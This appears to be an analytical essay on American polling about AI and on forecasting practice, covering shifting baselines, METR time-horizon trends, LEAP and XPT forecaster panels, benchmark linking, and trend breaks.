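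Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared these three polls with two others and found more negative than positive views in all five. But the wording greatly affected how many people were positive. Only 9% chose the positive answer in each of the Pew and Gallup polls, which offer a middle answer, while 34% said that AI would do more good than harm in the Quinnipiac poll, which does not.

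### Have Americans got used to AI?

If Americans had got used to AI the way people seem to get used to unusual weather, their excitement and concern should both have weakened as AI spread. In Pew's surveys, only excitement did. Pew's question has no option for people who feel neither, so someone who had stopped caring would probably choose "equally concerned and excited", but the share choosing that answer fell from 45% to 37%.

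Gallup's figures for 2023 to 2025 fit habituation better, since fewer people thought AI harmful as more people tried it. But that decline had almost entirely reversed by 2026, and the reversal was largest among young adults. The share of people aged 18 to 29 who said "more harm" rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. They were less negative than Americans as a whole in 2023 and are now more negative. If using AI made people calmer about it, young adults should have been the first to calm down, because they are among the heaviest users. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults.

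The polling company YouGov asked the most direct question about habituation, which was how people felt about *advances* in AI. Respondents could choose as many feelings as they liked. In March 2025, 54% felt cautious, 47% concerned and 44% skeptical. A year later, the figures for cautious and concerned were the same, while skeptical had fallen to 38% (YouGov, 2026). Each poll included about 1,100 people, so the six-point drop is barely larger than chance would produce.

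The flat line in Pew's series could be a sign of habituation, since AI improved enormously between 2023 and 2026, but the question could also have missed a rise in concern. Someone who was uneasy in 2023 and frightened in 2026 would answer "more concerned than excited" both times, so the question can saturate just as a benchmark can. It also measures only the balance of the two feelings, so it would miss a change in which both grew or both faded.

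The best evidence that Americans have got used to AI comes from questions that Quinnipiac asked twice. The figures below are from the trend tables that Quinnipiac University (2026) published with its poll:

| Share of US adults who said | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| They had used AI to research topics they were curious about | 37% | 51% |
| They had used AI to analyse data | 17% | 27% |
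| AI affected their daily lives a lot or some | 53% | 50% |
| They knew a great deal or a good amount about AI | 47% | 45% |
| AI would reduce the number of jobs | 56% | 70% |

Many more people were using AI, but they did not feel that it affected their lives any more than before. People who had adjusted to AI would answer like this, because a tool they use every day no longer seems to be changing anything. But the figures also fit a simpler explanation, that many new users were asking chatbots what they used to type into a search engine, and their lives really did change little. To tell these explanations apart, pollsters would have to ask the same people what they did before they had AI.

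In these figures, worry about the future also poorly tracks what people notice in the present. The share expecting job losses rose by 14 points, while the effect people felt on their daily lives stayed flat. People may have been reacting to news about AI, or to what they expected it to do next.

### "Too fast" and "faster than expected"

In the most recent poll on the pace of AI, 64% of US adults said it was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace. The AP-NORC Center surveyed 2,140 people in late September 2026 (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). People who say "too fast" are comparing the speed they perceive with the speed they would like, and they can be wrong about the first, so the poll does not show that the public has noticed how fast AI is improving.

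The observer in the toy model thought AI doubled in ability every 16 months when it doubled every four. If she believes that schools and employers need two years to adjust to each doubling, she will say that AI is moving too fast, even though she underestimates its speed by a factor of four. If she then reads about layoffs and decides that schools and employers need three years, she will feel more strongly that AI is moving too fast without having learned anything about what it can do. A whole population could shift this way, so that the share saying "too fast" rises while people's estimates of AI's speed stay the same or even fall.

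Quinnipiac asked a question closer to perceived speed, whether AI was moving faster than people had expected, about as fast, or not as fast. In March 2026, 51% said faster, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast. The parties differed much less on this question than on whether AI was moving too fast. Democrats were seven points more likely than Republicans to say that AI was moving faster than they had expected (58% to 51%), but 22 points more likely to say in the AP-NORC poll that it was moving too fast (76% to 54%). The polls were six months apart, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the partisan disagreement is about how fast AI should move rather than how fast it is moving.

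Quinnipiac's result is the strongest survey evidence against the idea that everyone has normalized AI progress, since 51% of the public still reported being surprised. Hindsight bias would lower that number, so the share may well have been higher if people had compared AI's progress with forecasts they had written down earlier.

In Quinnipiac's poll, 54% of both Gen Z (born 1997–2008) and baby boomers said that AI was moving faster than they expected. Pauly's account of fisheries scientists implies instead that people who arrive later should see less change, so young adults should be less surprised by AI than their grandparents. The oldest group, born before 1946, had the lowest share, at 42%, but 14% of them gave no answer. Still, nearly everyone old enough to answer a poll in 2026 was a teenager or adult when chatbots arrived, so a difference between generations may not have had time to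 appear.

Respondents did not say what they had expected, so someone who had expected nothing could be surprised by modest progress. The question's phrase "the pace of AI development" might also mean either how capable AI has become or how quickly it has spread to phones and offices. There is no earlier figure to compare with 51%, so nobody can tell whether surprise is growing or fading.

The polls on whether AI is advancing too fast do not form a series either, because each pollster asked the question differently. Pew found in February 2026 that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. An Economist/YouGov poll reported in May put "too fast" at 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and AP-NORC later found 64%. This apparent rise and fall may not reflect changes in opinion. Pew let people say they were not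 sure, and 16% did. Among those who gave an opinion, 75% said "too quickly" in the Pew poll, compared with about 66% in the AP-NORC poll. That nine-point difference could come from the wording, the sample or a real change in opinion.

### What people believe AI can do

If the public underrated AI, this would be clearest in answers to questions about what AI can do now. The most useful of these questions compare AI with people, because human ability has hardly changed since 2023. Someone who has forgotten what GPT-4 was like can still say whether today's AI drives better than a person, so a shifted baseline should not affect their answer.

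In 2023 and 2026, Gallup asked Americans whether AI did various tasks better than people, worse, or about as well. The share saying AI did worse fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Nearly all of that shift was to "about as well", not "better". Views on hiring recommendations were essentially unchanged. The share saying AI did better rose only for helping students with homework, from 26% to 29%. Americans still tended to rate AI below people on every task included in both surveys.

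So beliefs moved in the right direction, but slowly. Over those three years, for example, driverless taxis became an ordinary way to travel in several American cities, and about one person in 14 stopped thinking that AI drives worse than people. Those who still think so are not necessarily mistaken, since most self-driving cars need a person to watch them, and many people have never ridden in one that doesn't.

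The public appears more evenly divided on other questions. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* describes a July 2026 poll in which 33% said AI thinks better than the average person, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. Compared with the average college professor, 30% said AI thinks better and 29% said worse. On questions that need factual knowledge, 44% thought AI was better than people and 18% thought it was worse. On complex reasoning, 33% said better and 28% said worse, and on creativity, 25% said better and 37% said worse.

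The figure for complex reasoning is the hardest to reconcile with AI's test results. A year earlier, AI had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which very few people could do. But respondents may have been thinking of other kinds of reasoning, such as working out how to deal with a difficult colleague, for which there is no agreed score. The heaviest users of AI were the most likely to say it was better than people on all three kinds of question. Using AI may teach people what it can do, or people who are already impressed may use it more.

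None of these polls tests knowledge, because their questions have no agreed right answers. A pollster could test it by asking whether AI has ever won a medal at the mathematical Olympiad, or how long a programming job the best AI can finish. The closest evidence in the polls is about fake videos. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 56% of Americans were very or somewhat confident that they could tell a real video from one made by AI, but 28% said they had shared a video and later found out that AI had made it. The 28% leaves out people who never found out. These results are a small sign that people underrate what AI can produce, though Quinnipiac did not report how many of the confident people had shared such a video.

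### How much attention AI gets

People can worry about AI when a pollster raises it but seldom think about it otherwise. Quinnipiac found 80% of Americans very or somewhat concerned about AI in March 2026. When pollsters ask people to name the country's most important problem without offering a list, hardly anyone mentions AI.

The AI Digest forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. According to Epoch AI, the 2024 share was between 0.38% and 0.45%, depending on which months one counts, so the forecasters were predicting more than a fourfold increase. The actual rise was from about four people in 1,000 to about six.

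Some forecasters had predicted more than 5% because they expected AI to cost many people their jobs or frighten them. The group's revenue forecasts were too low, so they did not overestimate everything about AI. They seem to have assumed that the public would react to the progress they could see coming. But people can name only so many problems, and AI competes with prices, immigration and other concerns. A low figure for AI is therefore weak evidence of whether people think it has improved.

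Awareness of AI has also grown more slowly. The share of people who had heard a lot about AI rose by seven points a year from 2022 to 2025, but by only one point in the year to February 2026. Part of the slowdown may be because Pew removed a short introduction to the question in 2026. The 2026 survey also came before the mathematical proofs of that autumn.

Counting news stories or internet searches after each major release would better test whether attention fades. If people were getting used to AI, releases of similar importance should produce smaller and smaller peaks in these counts. But more frequent releases would also produce smaller peaks. And as with the tweets about the weather, less comment would not mean that people had forgotten anything.

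Studies of AI in the news have mostly looked at what people argue about. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed 30 AI professionals in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They grouped the arguments into three debates about how developers make AI, whether it has something like a mind, and how people ought to use it. They also identified four difficulties people face in making sense of AI, including keeping up with the pace of new information. If people who work on AI find that hard, everyone else may well be out of date.

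### Changing questions and a changing subject

Part of the rise in concern about AI in Pew's surveys may come from people judging a different technology. In 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained that they learn tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. It now asks about "artificial intelligence (AI)". Roser notes that the answer options stayed the same and that Pew treats the results as one trend. But nobody who answered in 2021 could have been thinking of ChatGPT. In 2026, Gottfried and colleagues asked people what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten mentioned chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, and 7% images and videos. Pew had never asked this before, so the share who would have mentioned robots in 2021 is unknown.

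Pew's series on ChatGPT use has a smaller problem of the same kind. Until 2025 Pew asked whether people had *ever used* ChatGPT, and in 2026 it reported how many *ever use* it. Someone who tried it once in 2023 and then stopped might say yes to the old question and no to the new one, so the rise from 34% to 44% may be an underestimate.

One of the few long-running series on belief about machine intelligence asks about robots. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) calls long-run, comparable opinion data on AI rare and describes two YouGov surveys that have run twice a year since 2021. One asks people to choose between statements, including, in Our World in Data's wording, that "most robots" have already become more intelligent than humans. Someone thinking of her robot vacuum cleaner would correctly reject this statement, whatever she believed about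 chatbots. Anthis and colleagues point out that the word "AI" is also ambiguous, since on social media it can mean the software that selects posts, a fake user who writes them, or the subject people are posting about.

Comparing results from different pollsters is riskier still. In March 2025, YouGov found that 37% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. In September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that it could threaten human survival. Concern may well have grown, but "could potentially threaten" is a much weaker claim than "will cause the end of". The pollsters also choose their samples differently. Quinnipiac phones random numbers, while YouGov selects people from a panel that anyone can join. Roser left such opt-in polls out of his comparison, and cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that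 the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% of that age group agreed.

Nearly all of these figures are for the United States, where people are unusually gloomy about AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which people had more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, 35% of Americans called AI's effect on society today negative and 10% called it positive. Americans were also more pessimistic than people in most of the 32 countries surveyed about how AI would affect jobs and online disinformation. Even if concern has held steady in America, people elsewhere may have reacted differently.

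Ipsos also runs the survey series that comes closest to asking how much AI has changed things. Each year since 2022, it has asked people in many countries whether they agree with a set of statements, which Stanford HAI reproduces. One is that products and services using AI "have profoundly changed my daily life in the past 3–5 years". The period moves forward with each survey. In the 2022 survey it began between 2017 and 2019, and in the 2025 survey between 2020 and 2022. In 2028 it will begin in 2023 at the earliest, after ChatGPT came out, so even a respondent with a perfect memory will have to leave out the chatbot's arrival.

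## Forecasting practices that keep the baseline fixed

The starting point of Ipsos' question moves forward every year, but forecasters can keep theirs fixed by recording the state of AI when they make a forecast and measuring later progress from there. Several other habits also help, each by correcting a different error.

### Writing forecasts down

Warning people about hindsight bias does little to remove it, but someone who wrote her forecast down can reread it. The forecast needs a probability, a date and resolution criteria, which are the rules for deciding whether the event happened. Cotra could tell in March 2026 that her January forecast of time horizons had been too low because she had published a median and a range.

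Todd's record shows why the details matter. In March 2025 he published rough figures for what AI would do by the end of 2026. When he reviewed them 19 months later, he could only say that about three were on track and "three or four" were too slow. From August 2025 he made formal forecasts with ranges for LEAP. By Todd's count, three of the outcomes fell inside his ranges, and his forecasts for the other two were much too slow.

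Keeping a record of forecasts may not make anyone a better forecaster. Steinhardt and Todd both improved after checking their past forecasts, but the faster trend was also becoming more obvious at the time. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) points out that people get few rounds of predicting, checking and improving when each question takes years to resolve. Resolution criteria can also settle a question in a way that misses its point, as the Clay Institute's two-year rule does for the Millennium Problems.

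Forecasters should also write down the current state of AI and check that their information is up to date. When AI Digest's survey about 2025 opened, the best score on FrontierMath was 2%, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that it was 24% once OpenAI had announced o3. A forecast of 40% was 20 times the old score but less than twice the new one.

### Asking the same people again

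When the average answer to a survey changes, people may have changed their minds, or different people may have replied. Researchers can rule out the second explanation by asking the same people the same question again.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panellists twice how much AI would matter by 2040. It reports that the average answers moved only a little, but the level that people thought most likely moved more. Among experts who answered both times, the share who favoured "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. The superforecasters' most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025, with 38%, to "technology of the century" in 2026, with 43%.

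The comparison covers only nine months, and panellists who stay may differ from those who drop out. It shows how expectations changed but not whether panellists remember their old ones, which researchers could test by asking them to recall their first answers before giving new ones.

### Starting from the trend

Forecasters who extrapolate a measured trend take the rate of change from records instead of memory, so a shifted baseline cannot distort it. Extrapolation also prevents exponential growth bias if they multiply by a constant factor for each period. They can then adjust the forecast, but they have to give a reason for expecting the trend to change.

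The XPT provides some evidence for this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared participants' forecasts on the 38 resolved questions with two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either algorithm. The median of all their forecasts did better, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm.

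This comparison makes the rules look better than they are, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Suppose 20 independent disasters each have a 5% chance of happening. Over many such sets of questions, a forecaster who correctly gives each one 5% will get better Brier scores than one who always says 0%. But there is a 36% chance that none of the disasters in a given set happens, and then the forecaster who says 0% gets a perfect score.

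The no-change rule would also have done worse than the forecasters on AI benchmarks, because they underestimated how much scores would rise, while the rule would have predicted no rise at all. *Hurdles of using forecasting* suggests that people can pick up the same habit of expecting little change from short-term forecasting, where they learn that "things will change more slowly than you think". That may be bad advice about the longer term.

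The XPT's participants seem to have followed this advice on AI. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with the default assumptions in a model by Epoch AI. Epoch assumed that spending on the largest training runs would grow by 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters' forecasts implied 6% to 11%. Over six years, spending would grow 6- to 49-fold at Epoch's rates and less than double at the superforecasters' rates.

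The superforecasters' starting point was also low. In 2022, they expected spending of $35 million in 2024, but Epoch estimated that it had already reached $60 million in 2023. Even with the right growth rate, their final figure would have been too low.

### Time horizons in 2026

One of LEAP's questions shows how much it matters to start from the trend. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon METR had published was 1.5 hours. The panellists forecast the longest horizon by the end of the year and the date when AI would reach eight hours. The table compares their median answers with three simple extrapolations. METR estimated that 50% horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and it says the 80% trend is very similar.

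| Forecast | End of 2026 | Reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 3.4 hours | September 2027 |
| Doubling every 131 days | 5.8 hours | March 2027 |
| Doubling every 4 months | 6.4 hours | February 2027 |
| LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| LEAP superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| LEAP public sample | 3 hours | 2037 |

The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was the same as the seven-month extrapolation, which assumes close to the average pace since 2019. Extrapolating from the faster pace since 2023 would have given a forecast of nearly six hours.

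The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile. Going from 3.4 hours to eight requires about one and a quarter doublings. If that takes from the end of 2026 until at least the start of 2030, each doubling lasts 29 months or more, so progress would have to become at least four times slower as soon as 2026 ended. The medians come from separate questions, so perhaps no single expert believed both. But a panellist who had extended the trend before answering would have noticed the conflict and needed a reason to expect such a slowdown.

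On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened and before it closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Measured in doublings, that result covered nearly nine-tenths of the growth the median expert expected by the end of the year.

Some of the jump may come from a late measurement. METR warns that its page is not a complete record of the most capable models and that a result can appear long after it starts measuring. Todd says AI had already reached three hours in April. If so, the 1.5-hour figure the panellists saw was probably out of date by the time many of them answered.

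Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, with a confidence interval from 104 to 158. At those rates, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April would grow to between 4.6 and 8.2 hours by the end of the year, so even the slow end is above every group's median. As of October, METR had not published an 80% horizon for any newer model. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update reported that the exponential trend was continuing on tasks a machine can check.

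The year-end forecasts therefore cannot be scored yet, but the experts' median is only about 10% above Mythos Preview's result in the spring. Todd forecast six hours, with a range of about five to nine, and thought in October that this was on track. The 2030 date for eight hours looks much too late. If Mythos Preview was on the trend and horizons have kept doubling every 129 days, AI passed eight hours around the beginning of November. Even with a seven-month doubling time, it would reach eight hours in February 2027.

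The rate at which METR's time horizons double is more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's estimates of human times were all too high or all too low by as much as people typically differ from each other, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. A forecast that horizons will double by a certain date is therefore safer than a forecast that they will reach 3.4 hours.

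### Rerunning old models and linking tests

Developers can correct a shifted baseline by running an old model on today's tasks to see what it could do. When a new test replaces an old one, they can also run old models on the new test to connect the two and keep earlier progress visible.

When METR moved to its larger set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated GPT-5's horizon, which rose by about 55% though the model was the same. If METR had only added new models' results to the old chart, this difference between the tests would have looked like progress. At the old test's doubling time of 165 days, it is equivalent to about three and a half months of progress.

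When METR changed its set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, while its estimate since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. So the estimate of recent progress depended heavily on the choice of tasks, even with old models included.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared time horizons on METR's old and new task sets for seven models measured on both. Each doubling on the old set corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39), so multiplying every old horizon by the same number does not give the new ones. Horizons were shorter on the new set for weaker models such as GPT-4 and longer for stronger ones.

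The result can also depend on how analysts express the scores. Costa compared six models on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test. Gains on the two tests were about the same size when he compared the odds of a right answer. Gains on MMLU-Pro were 1.3 times as large as on MMLU when he used plain percentages, and twice as large when he used the logarithms of the percentages.

Linking the two tests reliably would require more models. Costa estimates that 23 to 31 would have to take both tests before researchers could reliably detect a 10% departure from a simple conversion. That would be a lot of work for METR, which runs each model about 1,000 times and needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate it.

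Researchers have to link the new test to the old one before the old one saturates. Weak models fail almost everything on a hard new test and strong models pass almost everything on an easy old one, so only models in between help link the two. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said that even the larger set of tasks was nearly saturated, less than a month after METR announced the set.

Companies can withdraw their old models, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-5. Costa proposes repeatedly testing a fixed group of open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. None of the 35 open-weight models in his sample had a METR horizon. METR's log lists horizons for several others, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, so the gap may come partly from which models he chose and from his use of METR's newer test. Still, open-weight models have the fewest recorded results, even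 though they will be the easiest to rerun in ten years.

### Milestones with dates

Someone used to AI may barely react to the latest doubling, but she can still tell whether AI has done something she said it would not do by 2027. Yes/no records of whether lakes froze made the effects of climate change seem larger, but no comparable finding is known for AI.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, recommends that governments use milestones as triggers for reassessing their plans. Its examples include AI completing software projects that take people several weeks and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Officials who expect slow progress would have to reconsider if either happened. Agreeing on the trigger beforehand also guards against concept change, because it makes it harder to decide afterwards that the achievement never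 mattered.

Milestone triggers need exact definitions. "Substantially automated" could mean many things, and METR's time horizons are much shorter when AI has to succeed 80% of the time rather than half the time. Milestones also hide how close a miss was, and they can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. Forecasters can avoid both problems by keeping the underlying data series alongside the milestone.

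### Pooling forecasts, and asking machines

Averaging many people's forecasts, or taking the median, removes much of the error particular to each person. In the XPT, the median was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. The median forecasts for 2025 were also close on four of the five benchmarks.

Pooling forecasts does not remove an error that everyone shares. Suppose an outdated baseline makes every forecast one doubling too low, and each forecaster also makes a personal error of about two doublings in either direction. The typical error of one forecaster is the square root of 1² + 2², or 2.2 doublings. Averaging 25 forecasts reduces it to 1.1, but averaging a million only reduces it to 1. The XPT superforecasters' forecasts on AI were well below the actual results, and asking more people like them would not have helped much.

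Forecasting bots, AI systems that research a question and estimate a probability, might not share people's errors. On general questions they have nearly caught up with professionals. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question on Metaculus, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points. A team of all 274 bots did worse, trailing the professionals by 12 points, so pooling helps only if most of the forecasts are reasonably good.

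There is some dispute about how good the bots are. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, says that ForecastBench, a leading comparison of bots and superforecasters, relies on human forecasts that are two years old and answered different questions from the bots' (Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*). That objection does not apply to Wilson's results, where bots and humans answered the same questions, but four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual bot.

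The bots don't seem to do any better at forecasting AI. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, and it solved one in September. Alexander adds that some experts don't think forecasting AI poses a special problem. The bots may have an outdated baseline too, since they learned about AI from text written before their training ended, though they can search for newer information.

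### Breaks in the trend

Extrapolation fails when a trend bends, and it can be hard to tell whether one has. OpenAI's data on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, showed a break in the trend, but the Epoch Capabilities Index and another measure of capability did not. In early December 2026, METR's researchers suggested that the measures disagree because models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer outputs, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

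There may also have been a break at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

That interval leads to very different forecasts. If the growth of time horizons sped up by the same factor from 20 April, a 1.5-hour horizon would reach about 9 hours by the end of the year at 1.3 times the old rate, 22 hours at twice that rate, and 86 hours at three times that rate. Outsiders cannot narrow the range by checking the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

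The trend might also have been too steep to begin with. Some of the doublings since 2023 were between two and 30 minutes, a range where Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly harder for AI, so forecasters should not count on the same pace beyond it. Mythos Preview's result gives no sign of a slowdown so far, but METR's tests have too few long tasks to be sure. Metavert reports that reviewers of runs on tasks longer than eight hours rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes as illegitimate.

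Naam objects that even a correct extrapolation is of little use for judging real work. He found that the 80% horizons inferred from Epoch's index were 33 times as long as the tasks AI manages inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those it manages inside Google. If those ratios stayed the same, benchmarks would overstate what AI can do but would show its pace correctly. Naam says the ratios are changing, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated horizons did. But this evidence covers only four months at one company, so it is too early to say how internal and extrapolated horizons will compare in the long run.

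### Thin records

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones and needed to relate each system's training compute to its time horizon. Of the 62 AI systems released by 12 August 2026 in his sample, only seven had public figures for both, so he audited the evidence instead. Companies had not published enough to estimate the training compute of 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed system in the sample from 2026.

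METR also supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, or 73%. These results share tasks, methods and modelling choices, so a mistake in one of these could affect all 52. METR's correction in March 2026, which lowered the horizons of several recent models at once, was a small example.

Costa selected the sample himself and does not claim it is complete. He does not think forecasting AI is impossible, but he wants a dated forecast to state the version of the test, the tools and computing budget the AI may use, how the test connects to earlier ones, and how the forecaster will check the result after the test changes.

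Panellists answering the LEAP question on time horizons received a baseline from one set of tasks, and in November METR published results on a new set with much longer tasks. If the new tasks change the horizons as much as the last revision changed GPT-5's, switching tests would change the results by more than the gap between the experts' forecast and Mythos Preview's result.

### The wording of LEAP's scenarios

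Even careful forecasters can write a question that people read in different ways. LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked what share of the panel would choose each description as the best match. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the descriptions and how the institute reported the answers.

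The slow scenario included AI that could book a week's family holiday, control household robots that load a dishwasher, and do about half of all freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. According to the post, offering nothing slower might lead panellists to think of a great deal of progress as the minimum. One of the LEAP study's authors replied that "best match" covered anything slower than the slow scenario. Some panellists had the opposite complaint, that AI had already achieved what the slow scenario described.

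Both complaints are understandable, since the scenario combined fields that move at different speeds. METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and, after a correction in March, put its 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, so the software part had arrived within months on METR's tidier tasks. Metaculus forecasters did not expect the household robots until 2032, and a panellist who judged both parts correctly still had to choose one scenario.

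The post also objected that predicted vote shares are not probabilities, and the institute revised its report in response. A panellist who was 51% sure that 30% of the panel would choose the slow scenario and a panellist who was 99% sure would both answer "30%". The LEAP author defended reading such answers as probabilities as a known method for questions with no objective answer, but agreed that readers needed a clearer explanation.

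The form of the answer can matter even more than the description. The post cites an earlier survey by the same institute, in which people gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. To detect this effect, researchers would have to give different versions to different people, because the same wording would push people the same way each time they were asked. The LEAP author says the panel is testing this.

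### Beyond technical trends

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who forecast AI capabilities well did so largely by trusting straight lines on logarithmic charts, and that this skill does not carry over to politics, geopolitics, culture or the economy. Her main example is Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. He correctly foresaw chatbots that write notes to themselves, AI agents, and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. But he wrongly expected the internet to split into separate ideological versions, and the surge of AI propaganda was smaller than he feared.

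AI 2027 made a similar mistake. It predicted that China would bring its AI companies and computing power under central control by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with each other. Nardo thinks that politics will increasingly determine how AI develops, and that nobody can extrapolate how Trump's advisers or the public will react to it.

She is probably right about single decisions like these, because there is no data series to extrapolate. Her point is less clearly right for quantities that people have measured for years. In the XPT, simple rules did well on many questions that had nothing to do with AI. Pew's figures on concern about AI have barely moved since 2023, so a no-change rule would have predicted them well.

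Revenue is somewhere in between. It has a measured trend, but forecasters have still underestimated it because growth sped up. Todd notes that even AI 2027 expected the largest AI company to be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.
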